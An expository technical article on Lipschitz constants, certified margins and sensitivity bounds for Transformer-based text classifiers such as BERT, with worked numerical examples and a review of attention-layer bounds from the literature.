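# Lipschitz constraints and local smoothness in neural text classifiers

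## What a Lipschitz constraint says about a text classifier

A text classifier maps a text to one score per class. The classes might be positive and negative for a film review, or a set of topics for a news story. A common way to build a classifier is to take a language model pretrained on a large body of text, add a classification layer, and train the whole model on labelled examples (fine-tuning). The result can be accurate but still fragile. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) note in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that a typo or a synonym can be enough to change a model's prediction.

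A Lipschitz constraint, named after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, limits this kind of fragility by capping how far a function's output can move for a given change in its input. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) connect the property to robustness, generalisation and the course of training. Applying it to text takes some care, because a sentence is not a point in space and "the output" may mean a raw score, a probability or just the predicted class.

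### From a sentence to a probability

A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, first converts a review such as "The film is not bad" into numbers. A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, here one per word, and adds a marker at each end, which makes seven tokens. A lookup table then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller standard version of BERT. The sentence is now an array of 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers.

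Twelve Transformer layers update these vectors. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between the tokens, and a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. The classification layer takes the final vector of the opening marker and computes two logits, which are class scores with no fixed range. Suppose the logits are 2.5 for "positive" and −1.5 for "negative". Softmax exponentiates both and divides each result by the sum of the two results, which gives probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018.

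The classifier maps embeddings to logits through a continuous function $f$ from $\mathbb{R}^{5376}$ to $\mathbb{R}^2$. The steps before the embeddings, tokenization and table lookup, are discrete, so no token lies one per cent of the way from "bad" to "good". Derivatives therefore exist only from the embeddings onward, and a bound that starts from the text must account for the tokenizer and lookup table without them.

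### Global and local constants

The definition needs only a distance $d_X$ between inputs and a distance $d_Y$ between outputs. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), a paper on controllers rather than text, gives it in this general form, which happens to be the form that text requires. A function is Lipschitz if some number $L$ satisfies

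$$d_Y(f(x), f(x')) \le L \cdot d_X(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the global Lipschitz constant. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), a paper on language models, uses the same definition. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality, so an upper bound on the constant still gives a valid but weaker guarantee.

The local Lipschitz constant is defined by the same inequality, with $x$ and $x'$ restricted to a neighbourhood of one input. It is never larger than the global constant and can be far smaller. It also depends on the neighbourhood's size, which is easy to forget when comparing published numbers.

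For vanishingly small neighbourhoods the Jacobian supplies the answer. This is the matrix of first derivatives, $J(x)_{ij} = \partial f_i / \partial x_j$, with one row per logit and one column per input number. A tiny perturbation $\delta$ of the embeddings moves the logits by approximately $J(x)\delta$, and the most that $J(x)$ can stretch any vector is its spectral norm,

$$\|J(x)\|_2 = \max_{\|v\|_2 = 1} \|J(x)v\|_2.$$

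With Euclidean distances on both sides, the local constant decreases to $\|J(x)\|_2$ as the neighbourhood shrinks around $x$. Luo and colleagues give the standard result that, for a function with a single output on a convex domain, the global constant is the supremum of the gradient norm over all inputs. Embedding space is convex, but the set of points that correspond to actual texts is not, so a constant for the whole space may reflect a steep region that contains none of those points.

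The spectral norm measures sensitivity in the worst direction, and most directions are much less sensitive. If the logit gap between two classes has a gradient of length 2 in 5,376 dimensions, its slope in a random direction is typically about $2/\sqrt{5376}$, or 0.03. A small step along the gradient can therefore change the gap about 70 times as much as random noise of the same size added at the same point.

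The global Lipschitz constants of simple components are known exactly or almost exactly. Luo and colleagues list 1 for ReLU, the activation that sets negative numbers to zero, and about 1.13 for GELU, the smoother activation used in BERT. They list ½ for softmax and ¼ for the sigmoid. Some earlier papers gave 1 for both, which is still a valid upper bound. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combined function is at most the product of their constants. Standard self-attention, however, has no finite constant that holds over all inputs.

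### Bounded, small and proportional

Discussions of Lipschitz constraints often conflate three claims. The first is that the output changes by at most $L$ times the input change, which is all the Lipschitz property means. The second is that the output changes little for the inputs of interest. This is local smoothness, and it requires the local constant to be small, not just finite. The third is that the output change is proportional to the size of the perturbation, so doubling a perturbation in the same direction doubles the output change, and a log-log plot of the two has a slope of 1.

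*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses typical wording when it says Lipschitz continuity ensures that "small changes in input lead to proportionally small and predictable changes in output". This is roughly right if "proportionally" means "at most in proportion", but Lipschitz continuity does not imply that the output actually changes in proportion to the input.

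Two functions of one variable illustrate how these claims differ. The line $f(t) = 1000t$ has a global Lipschitz constant of 1000 and responds in exact proportion to its input, but moving the input by only 0.01 moves the output by 10. The parabola $f(t) = t^2$ changes little near zero, but it has no global Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit. Its response is also not proportional, since doubling a perturbation from zero quadruples the change in output.

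A function that is flat and then steep is a more instructive case for neural networks. Let $f(t)$ be 0 up to $t = 0.9$, climb with slope 10 until $t = 1$, and stay at 1 after that. Two ReLU units are enough to build it: $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.9) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1)$. Its global Lipschitz constant is 10. Starting from $t = 0$, perturbations of 0.45 and 0.9 leave the output unchanged, but a perturbation of 0.95 moves it by 0.5. The function always satisfies its Lipschitz bound, yet its response is not proportional to the distance from zero. The local constant at $t = 0$ is zero, which is correct for small neighbourhoods but does not reveal the step.

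A low Lipschitz constant is not evidence that a text classifier responds in proportion to changes in its input, since a classifier can satisfy a Lipschitz bound without doing so.

### When the response is proportional

Proportionality needs a limit on curvature, meaning on how fast the Jacobian itself changes from place to place. Let $g$ be the difference between two fixed logits, let $u$ be a direction of length 1, and let $s$ be the slope of $g$ at $x$ in that direction. The linear prediction for a step of size $\delta$ is $s\delta$. Suppose now that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance:

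$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(y)\|_2 \le \beta \|x - y\|_2.$$

After a distance $t$ the slope can have drifted from $s$ by at most $\beta t$. Adding up this drift from 0 to $\delta$ gives $\int_0^\delta \beta t \, dt$, and therefore

$$|g(x + \delta u) - g(x) - s\delta| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\delta^2.$$

This is a textbook lemma, which *Convex Optimization* (2014) proves for β-smooth functions. The word "smooth" is ambiguous. In optimisation, it describes a function whose gradient changes slowly, so even a very steep straight line is smooth. Work on robustness tends to use it for a function whose output changes little. "Low curvature" is a safer term for the optimisation sense.

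With a slope of $s = 2$ and $\beta = 10$, the linear prediction at $\delta = 0.04$ is 0.08. The error is at most $5 \times 0.0016 = 0.008$, or 10% of the prediction, so the true change lies between 0.072 and 0.088. At $\delta = 0.4$, the prediction is 0.8 and the error can also reach 0.8, so the true change could be anything from 0 to 1.6. The prediction grows with $\delta$ and the error bound with $\delta^2$, so the maximum error as a share of the prediction, $\beta\delta/(2s)$, grows in proportion to $\delta$.

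Two quantities in the literature correspond to parts of this inequality. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) applies the left-hand side to the training loss to measure how close to linear a function is near an input, and calls it "linearity approximation error". *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses curvature relative to the length of the gradient, which resembles the ratio $\beta/s$ in the example. A practical advantage of that ratio is that multiplying all logits by ten leaves it unchanged.

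The ratio also makes the bound less useful in directions where the slope is small. With $\beta$ still at 10 and a slope of 0.03, as for the random direction above, the bound keeps the error under 10% only up to a step of about 0.0006. Curvature along a random direction may well be much lower than the worst-case $\beta$, so the straight-line approximation may stay accurate beyond the step size guaranteed by the bound.

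Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, compare the two kinds of bound. A Lipschitz bound uses one number for the steepest slope in a region, regardless of the slope at the starting point, and covers networks with kinks, such as ReLU networks. Their curvature bound uses the gradient at the starting point plus a limit on curvature. It requires a twice-differentiable network and is strictly tighter once the region is small enough. In the running example, the slope within a distance of 0.4 cannot exceed $2 + 10 \times 0.4 = 6$, so a Lipschitz bound with $L = 6$ puts the change at $\delta = 0.04$ between −0.24 and 0.24. The curvature bound puts it between 0.072 and 0.088.

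### Logits and probabilities

Whether the classifier's response counts as small or proportional depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. In the example sentence, the logit gap is 4 and the probability of "positive" is 0.982. The table shows the effect of lowering that gap by 1, 2 and 4. Its last column gives the change in probability predicted from the slope at the starting point.

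| Fall in the logit gap | Remaining gap | Probability of "positive" | Change in probability | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Suppose perturbations of size 1, 2 and 4 had caused these three falls. The response would be exactly proportional to perturbation size on the logit scale. On the probability scale, making the perturbation four times larger would make the change sixteen times larger, which looks close to quadratic on a log-log plot. If the gap had started at 12, a fall of 4 would have changed the probability by only 0.0003, and the same model would have looked almost completely insensitive.

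A Lipschitz bound on the logits implies one on the probabilities. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so if the logits change by at most $L$ per unit of input, the probabilities change by at most $L/2$. The converse fails because a probability close to 1 can stay almost constant while the logits change a lot. Logits can also change without affecting the output. For example, adding 5 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the prediction. Measuring the gap between logits avoids both problems.

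### Measuring a change of text

There are at least three ways to measure the distance between two input texts. One is a norm in embedding space, which treats the sentence as a long list of numbers. Another is the number of substituted words. A third is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.

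Distance measures rank changes to a text differently. Turning "The film is not bad" into "The movie is not bad" takes five character edits or one word substitution and preserves the meaning. Deleting "not" and its space requires only four character edits but reverses the judgment. Counting word substitutions cannot measure this deletion because the two sentences differ in length. Researchers disagree about whether any of these measures fits a given task, but converting between them is a separate arithmetic problem that comes first.

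Even converting a Lipschitz constant between two norms on the same embeddings requires a factor. Sharifi and Fazlyab state the general inequality between norms. In the example, the Euclidean length of a perturbation with 5,376 entries can be up to $\sqrt{5376} \approx 73$ times its largest single entry, so a logit gap that moves by at most 1 per unit of Euclidean distance may move by up to about 73 when every entry changes by 1. A reported Lipschitz constant of 1 is therefore hard to interpret without the norm.

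For word substitutions, the conversion factor is a distance between embeddings. Suppose that a logit gap changes by at most 3 per unit of Euclidean distance, and that the two most distant vectors in the vocabulary are 1.5 apart. One substitution then changes the gap by at most 4.5. For $k$ substitutions in different positions, the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared individual distances, so the limit is $4.5\sqrt{k}$. If the attacker may only pick synonyms, and synonyms are within 0.4 of each other, the limit for the same network falls to $1.2\sqrt{k}$.

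Insertions and deletions are harder, because an ordinary norm compares position with position. Put "really" before "not", and every later token sits one place further on and faces the wrong partner. Abad Rocamora and colleagues deal with this through the ERP distance, a relative of the edit distance for sequences of vectors. It looks for the cheapest alignment of the two sequences, charging the distance between two vectors for a replacement and the length of the vector for an insertion or deletion. Their conversion factor from edits to embeddings is

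$$M(E) = \max\Big\{\max_i \|e_i\|,\ \max_{i,j}\|e_i - e_j\|\Big\},$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of character $i$. One edit moves the embedded text by at most $M(E)$ in ERP distance. They then multiply this factor by a constant for each later layer and get a bound on the logit gap per character edit. For a particular sentence the factor can be smaller, since only the characters that occur in the sentence are there to be replaced.

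Their classifier is a convolutional network that gives every character its own embedding, and the conversion depends on this. BERT uses a tokenizer before the embedding step. One typo in "terrible" can split a single token into several, which changes more than one vector and the length of the sequence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list the missing Lipschitz constant of tokenizers as an open obstacle to extending their method to Transformers.

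A guarantee for edits also does not imply a guarantee for embeddings, because it covers only the points in embedding space that correspond to some text. The classifier's output can still change steeply between those points.

### The margin rule

A user of a classifier mostly wants to know whether the predicted class can change, and the Lipschitz constant answers that only in combination with the margin. Write $c$ for the predicted class. The margin is its logit minus the highest other logit:

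$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \ne c} f_j(x).$$

The prediction can flip only if the margin $m(x)$, still computed for class $c$, falls to zero or below. If $L_m$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, a change of size $d$ can lower the margin by at most $L_m d$, so no change smaller than $m(x)/L_m$ can flip the prediction. For example, a margin of 4 and a constant of 8 give a safe radius of 0.5.

Sometimes the only known Lipschitz constant $L$ is for the whole logit vector. Luo and colleagues show that, with Euclidean distances, the safe radius is then $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the worst case, in which the winning logit falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. With a margin $m(x)$ of 4 and $L = 10$, the radius is about 0.28.

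The rule works in any metric, as long as the margin constant and the radius use the same one. For edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide the logit gap to each rival class by that gap's constant, take the smallest result and round down, since edits come in whole numbers. A margin of 4 that can shrink by at most 1.5 per edit stays positive after any two edits. In the word-substitution example, one arbitrary swap can move the gap by 4.5, so a margin of 4 does not guarantee the prediction against even a single swap. With synonyms only, the bound $1.2\sqrt{k}$ stays below 4 for up to eleven substitutions. Radii computed for real classifiers tend to be much smaller.

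A local constant can be used here only if it holds over the whole neighbourhood up to the claimed radius. Suppose the margin is $0.5 - f(t)$, where $f$ is the flat-then-steep function, and the input starts at $t = 0$. The slope there is zero, so dividing the margin by it would suggest an infinite safe radius, although the prediction flips at $t = 0.95$. The global constant of 10 gives a safe radius of 0.05, which is correct but 19 times smaller than the distance to the flip. A change beyond the safe radius may or may not flip the prediction, and the rule cannot determine which.

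Because the safe radius is the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, the constant alone is a poor measure of robustness. Multiplying the weights and biases of the classification layer by ten multiplies both the constant and the margin by ten, so every safe radius stays the same. Dividing them by ten makes the constant ten times smaller without enlarging any radius. A classifier that returns the same scores for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the lowest possible value.

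## What can be proved about the sensitivity of a Transformer

Applying the margin rule to a BERT classifier requires a Lipschitz constant for its twelve Transformer layers. Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but it does have one over token vectors with bounded norm. The resulting bounds are valid, but they become enormous when the layers are composed.

### Dot-product self-attention

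Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors of the $n$ tokens as they enter a layer, each with $d$ entries. One attention head has three learned matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ with $k$ rows each, and computes for token $i$

$$\mathrm{Att}(X)_i = V \sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_l)}, \qquad A = \frac{K^\top Q}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The score $x_i^\top A^\top x_j$ measures how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$. Softmax turns the $n$ scores of token $i$ into positive weights that sum to 1, so its output is a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by $V$. The BERT model in the earlier example runs twelve such heads in parallel in each layer, with $d = 768$ and $k = 64$.

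An attention head's weights $P_{ij}$ depend on the tokens, through scores that are computed by multiplying one token by another. If the weights were fixed, the head would be a linear map and its Lipschitz constant would be easy to compute.

### Why no finite constant covers every input

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz. They found inputs at which an entry of the Jacobian grows without limit.

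The simplest version uses tokens that are single numbers, with $V = 1$ and scores $a x_i x_j$ for some non-zero $a$. Put token $i$ at zero. All its scores are then zero, so it attends to every token with the same weight $1/n$, and its output is the plain mean $m$ of the tokens. Now move token $i$ by a tiny amount $h$. Its score with token $j$ changes by $a x_j h$, and softmax responds by changing the weight on token $j$ by $a(x_j - m)h/n$. The resulting change in the average is

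$$\frac{ah}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - m)\,x_j = a \,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_n)\, h.$$

Token $i$ is itself one of the tokens in the average, so it contributes another $h/n$. The slope is therefore $a\,\mathrm{Var} + 1/n$. Multiplying all the tokens by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, and the attention formula places no limit on their size.

For $a = 1$ and three tokens with the values 0, $t$ and $-t$, the variance is $2t^2/3$, and the slope at the first token is 1 for $t = 1$, 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. Kim and colleagues extend the argument to vectors and every $p$-norm, and show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not help.

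The steep slope lasts only for a short distance. With $t = 10$, moving the first token by 0.01 moves its output by 0.67, as the slope predicts. Moving the token by 1 brings the output only to about 10, instead of moving it by 67, because the output is an average of the tokens and can't exceed the largest of them. As in the flat-then-steep function, there is a steep stretch and a plateau, and the unbounded constant describes only the steep stretch.

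### Layer normalisation makes the constant finite

The proof needs tokens of unlimited size, and a Transformer does not feed such tokens to its attention layers. Layer normalisation rescales each token separately:

$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{std}(x)} + \beta.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The fraction has Euclidean length $\sqrt{d}$ whatever the size of $x$, so the output lies on an ellipsoid that depends only on $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

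With $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $d = 768$, that length is 27.7. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) report the same token size in *How Smooth Is Attention?* for a randomly initialised GPT-2, a text generator that also uses 768-dimensional vectors. They point out that the placement of the normalisation does not matter here, because attention receives normalised tokens whether the model normalises after each attention layer, as in the original design, or before it, as in many newer models. The embeddings themselves have a maximum length because the set of possible token inputs is finite, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*.

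Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if token size is limited, because its Jacobian is continuous and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum. This argument gives no estimate of that maximum, and Kim and colleagues warn that a Lipschitz guarantee with a huge constant is useless.

Normalisation can itself be very sensitive, because it divides by the standard deviation of the token's entries and so greatly magnifies a token whose entries are almost equal. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes that the formula above is not Lipschitz for this reason, and that adding a small number $\epsilon$ to the variance makes it Lipschitz. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) bounds the resulting constant by $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. BERT's standard configuration sets $\epsilon$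 to $10^{-12}$, so with $\gamma = 1$ the bound is a million, but the local constant is only about 1 for a token whose entries have a standard deviation of 1.

A function can have bounded output without having bounded slope. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) proves that normalised entries never exceed $\sqrt{d}$, even with $\epsilon = 0$, where normalisation has no Lipschitz constant.

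### How large the constant can get

Castin and colleagues restrict attention to $n$ tokens of Euclidean length at most $R$ and prove that the Lipschitz constant of one head is then at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|_2 \left( \|A\|_2^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n \right)^{1/2}.$$

Both input and output distances are Euclidean, with all the tokens concatenated into one vector. For large tokens, the bound grows roughly as $R^2\sqrt{n}$.

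When token $i$ moves by $h$, its scores move by up to $\|A\|_2 R h$, because each score multiplies the movement by another token, whose length is at most $R$. This changes the weights on tokens that are also up to $R$ long, which gives the second factor of $R$. The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ arises, for example, when all $n$ tokens attend to a single token. If $V$ is the identity, moving that token by $h$ moves all $n$ outputs by $h$, and these movements together make a vector of length $\sqrt{n}\,h$.

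Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, later improved the constant factor and obtained $\|V\|_2\sqrt{n}\,(1 + 2\|A\|_2R^2)$ under the same conditions.

Neither bound is useful for extremely long inputs, since both go to infinity with $n$. A mean-field analysis replaces the sequence by a distribution of tokens in space and measures how far one has to transport that distribution to turn it into another. This leads to a bound without $n$:

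$$\|V\|_2\,(1 + 3\|A\|_2R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|_2R^2}.$$

The table gives all three for one head with $\|A\|_2 = \|V\|_2 = 1$. The larger token size, 15.5, is roughly the mean size that Castin and colleagues found for text entering an attention layer of BERT. Some tokens are larger than this mean, so a strict bound for that layer would need a somewhat larger $R$.

| Token size $R$ | Tokens $n$ | Original $\sqrt{n}$ bound | Improved $\sqrt{n}$ bound | Mean-field bound |
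|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 39 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 400 | 77 | 60 | 30 |
| 15.5 | 100 | 8,300 | 4,800 | above $10^{211}$ |
| 15.5 | 400 | 16,700 | 9,600 | above $10^{211}$ |

For $R = 1$, the mean-field bound is tighter than the original one for sequences of 59 or more tokens. But for tokens of a realistic size, its exponential makes the mean-field bound useless at any length a classifier will process.

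The bounds depend on $\|A\|_2$ and $R$ only through the product $\|A\|_2R^2$, so the choice of $\|A\|_2 = 1$ matters only through its effect on that product, which is 240 in the lower half of the table. Castin and colleagues estimate a closely related quantity, $R^2\gamma$, at between $10^2$ and $10^3$ in pretrained BERT and GPT-2. Here $\gamma$ is the larger of $\lambda_{\max}/8$ and $-\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest real eigenvalues of $A$, and is unrelated to layer normalisation. Since $\gamma$ never exceeds $\|A\|_2$, a product of 240 is plausible for a real model and may well be too low.

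The same $\gamma$ appears in their lower bound. When $V$ is the identity, some input within the ball has a local constant of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1 + (n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}},$$

which is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ as long as $n \le 1 + e^{2R^2\gamma}$. With $R^2\gamma = 100$, this range extends beyond $10^{86}$ tokens, so it includes every real text. It can be much narrower for small tokens. If $A$ is the identity and $R = 1$, the condition already fails at three tokens.

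The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with $n$, but their values are far apart. When $A$ and $V$ are the identity, $R = 15.5$ and $n = 100$, the lower bound is about 10 and the upper bound is 4,800. The variance argument gives a slope of about 238 when one token is at zero and the others are split between two opposite points at distance 15.5 from it, so the worst case for this head is between 238 and 4,800.

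Even that worst case may be impossible for normalised tokens. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in the layer normalisation, every token has the same length and none can be zero. At the other extreme, Castin and colleagues note that an input of $n$ identical tokens has a local Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 for any $n$.

They also prove that the dependence on $R$ disappears for almost every arrangement of tokens as the arrangement is scaled up indefinitely. Each token then puts nearly all its attention weight on one other token, small changes in the input barely affect the softmax output, and the local constant is at most about $\|V\|_2\sqrt{n}$. The exceptions are arrangements in which two tokens tie for the highest score. In that limit, the local constant grows in proportion to $R^2$ only near the boundaries where attention switches from one token to another.

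Text generators use masked attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The corresponding bound has $n + 1$ in place of $4n + 1$, which roughly halves the bound to 4,200 for $n = 100$ and $R = 15.5$.

### The square root of n depends on the metric

Much of the dependence on sequence length comes from summing the movements of all tokens. Emadi instead measures a change by its effect on the most affected token. Averaging tokens with fixed weights cannot enlarge a perturbation measured this way, since an average of movements is no larger than the largest of them. The resulting bound for an attention head has no factor of $n$. In the example with $R = 15.5$, the bound is $1 + 2 \times 240 = 481$ for any number of tokens, assuming that the product of the norms of $Q$ and $K$, divided by $\sqrt{k}$, is also 1.

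This metric happens to suit a classifier under a one-word substitution. If the old and new words are each a single token, only one embedding changes, so the worst-token distance equals the ordinary Euclidean distance. The classification layer reads only the last layer's output for the opening marker, so the other $n - 1$ outputs of that layer, which account for much of the $\sqrt{n}$, do not affect the logits.

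For changes spread over many tokens, converting back to the Euclidean metric can increase the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. At $n = 100$, this raises 481 to about 4,800, the value from the improved bound.

### Twelve layers in a row

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) extends such results from one head to a network by working through a Transformer layer by layer. It uses the product rule for successive parts and the fact that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a layer $g$ with constant $L$ becomes $x + g(x)$, which has a constant of at most $1 + L$.

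Suppose that twelve residual attention layers have one head each and a constant of 8,300, and that every layer receives tokens no longer than 15.5. The bound for all twelve is

$$(1 + 8{,}300)^{12} \approx 10^{47}.$$

This leaves out most of the network. With twelve heads per layer, each with the same constant and an output matrix of norm 1, the bound rises to $10^{60}$. The feed-forward blocks add further factors. BERT's layers also contain 24 layer normalisations, which keep the tokens within the radius, and counting each at its worst-case value of a million would multiply the bound by another $10^{144}$.

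Repeated multiplication also magnifies any looseness in the bound for a single layer. A modest tightening of that bound, from 8,300 to 4,800, lowers the total from $10^{47}$ to $10^{44}$. In the worst-token metric, with 481 per layer, the total is $10^{32}$. These totals describe the same hypothetical stack but differ by up to fifteen orders of magnitude, so their size depends heavily on the method of calculation.

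A bound of $10^{47}$ proves that the output changes continuously and that a small enough perturbation cannot change the prediction. But for a margin of 4, the margin rule certifies a radius of only about $4 \times 10^{-47}$. Single-precision arithmetic has about seven significant digits, so it cannot represent a change that small to an ordinary embedding.

For all but extremely small perturbations, a simpler argument gives a better bound. Suppose that the final vector has length at most 15.5 and that the logit gap is a linear function of it with a gradient of length 1. The gap can then change by at most 31. A Lipschitz bound with a slope of $10^{47}$ already allows a change of 31 at a distance of about $3 \times 10^{-46}$, and it is the weaker bound at any greater distance.

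The number also gives no evidence that any input is this sensitive. Reaching it would take an input at which every layer is at its steepest, and a perturbation that leaves each layer pointing in exactly the direction to which the next is most sensitive. Two small matrices show how badly the product can fail:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

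Suppose two matrices are inverses of each other and each has a spectral norm of 10. The composition rule bounds the Lipschitz constant of their product by 100, but the true constant is 1 because the product leaves every vector unchanged. If twelve such matrices are applied in alternation, the bound grows to $10^{12}$ and the true constant is still 1.

### The contribution of softmax

The constant of ½ for softmax has a short proof. If $p$ is the vector of weights, its Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, with $p_j(1-p_j)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, derives the constant by adding up the absolute values in a column:

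$$p_j(1 - p_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} p_i p_j = 2p_j(1 - p_j) \le \tfrac12.$$

The matrix norm is the largest column sum for $p = 1$ and the largest row sum for $p = \infty$, where $p$ labels the norm. The matrix is symmetric, so both are at most ½. A standard interpolation inequality then gives the same bound for every $p$-norm in between, including the Euclidean norm.

The softmax constant of ½ cannot be smaller. With two options at probability ½ each, the Jacobian has entries of ±¼ and a spectral norm of exactly ½. With more than two options, the spectral norm approaches ½ but never reaches it, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Nair gives a numerical example with ten scores, two at 0 and eight at −20, in which a small change in the scores produces a ratio of output change to input change of 0.49999995.

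Using ½ instead of the older value of 1 for the softmax's Lipschitz constant halves the part of an attention bound that comes from changes in the attention weights. Over twelve layers in which this part dominates, the product of the layer bounds falls by a factor of about 4,000. The factor of $R^2$ remains because it comes from the scores computed before the softmax and the tokens averaged after it.

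### A bound that uses the attention pattern

The value ½ is a worst case over all possible weights. At a given input the weights are known, and softmax may be far less sensitive there. Yudin and colleagues use this in a bound on the Jacobian of one head at one input:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{Att}}(X)\|_2 \le \|V\|_2 \Big( \|P\|_2 + 2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2 \max_i \|\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_ip_i^\top\|_2 \Big),$$

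where $p_i$ contains the attention weights of token $i$ and $X$ is the matrix of tokens. The term $\|P\|_2$ covers the direct effect of moving the tokens in the average. The rest covers the indirect effect through the weights, and the final factor is the sensitivity of softmax for the most sensitive token. They prove that this factor is at most $p_{(1)}(1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)})$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. It is small when attention is nearly uniform or almost entirely on one token, and largest when two tokens share it equally.

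The next table shows the resulting bounds for $n = 100$, $R = 15.5$ and $\|A\|_2 = \|V\|_2 = 1$, with the same attention pattern for every token. The two right-hand columns cover the extremes of $\|X\|_2^2$, which is 240 if the tokens are at right angles to each other and close to 24,000 if they are almost parallel.

| Attention weights | Softmax factor | Tokens at right angles | Tokens almost parallel |
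|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 100 tokens | 0.01 | 6 | 480 |
| Half each on two tokens | 0.5 | 250 | 24,000 |
| 99% on one, 1% on another | 0.02 | 19 | 960 |

Most of these are far below 8,300, but one is almost three times as large. Yudin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can grow in proportion to $n$, which is worse than $\sqrt{n}$. They argue that the softmax factor more than compensates in practice. Their comparison on 5,000 images supports this, since their bound was the tightest across the heads and layers of a vision Transformer with 196 tokens. They made no such comparison on text. The softmax factor is also the basis of JaSMin, a training penalty they tested on image classifiers.

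The metric again determines whether concentrated attention counts as less sensitive. If attention is uniform over 100 tokens, raising half the scores by $h$ and lowering the other half by $h$ changes each weight by $0.01h$. The Euclidean length of the change is $10h$ in the scores and $0.1h$ in the weights, a ratio of 0.01. Emadi instead compares the largest change in any score with the total change in the weights. Both are $h$ here, so the ratio is 1, the highest possible.

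Emadi's exact formula for this ratio is $4s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the total weight of the group of tokens whose total is closest to one half. Attention can therefore become quite concentrated without becoming less sensitive by this measure, as long as the weights still divide into two groups with roughly equal totals. In three text generators early in pretraining, Emadi found that the largest weight rose on average from 0.010 to 0.174, while the ratio for the median token stayed near 1.

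Yudin and colleagues bound only the slope at $X$, but the attention pattern changes away from $X$. Without a limit on the pattern throughout the neighbourhood, a certificate must use the worst-case value of ½.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

An exact Lipschitz constant would show how loose the $10^{47}$ bound is, but computing one is hard even for networks much simpler than a Transformer. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Virmaux and Scaman that computing it exactly for fully connected and convolutional networks is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm that worked for every such network would also efficiently solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known.

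A ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output illustrates the difficulty. Each hidden unit is either off or on, and a unit that is on adds a fixed vector to the gradient. Finding the steepest region means finding which reachable combination of vectors has the longest sum. With 300 units there can be $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Because the vectors may partly cancel, choosing the longest ones may not give the longest sum. Transformers contain similar feed-forward blocks, and attention adds more problems like this. For example, Emadi's formula requires finding the most even split of a set of weights, which is a classic hard problem.

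NP-hardness applies to maximising a network's slope over a whole region, not to computing the slope at a single input, which takes fairly little computation. It is also a worst-case result over all networks, so it does not rule out good answers for particular ones.

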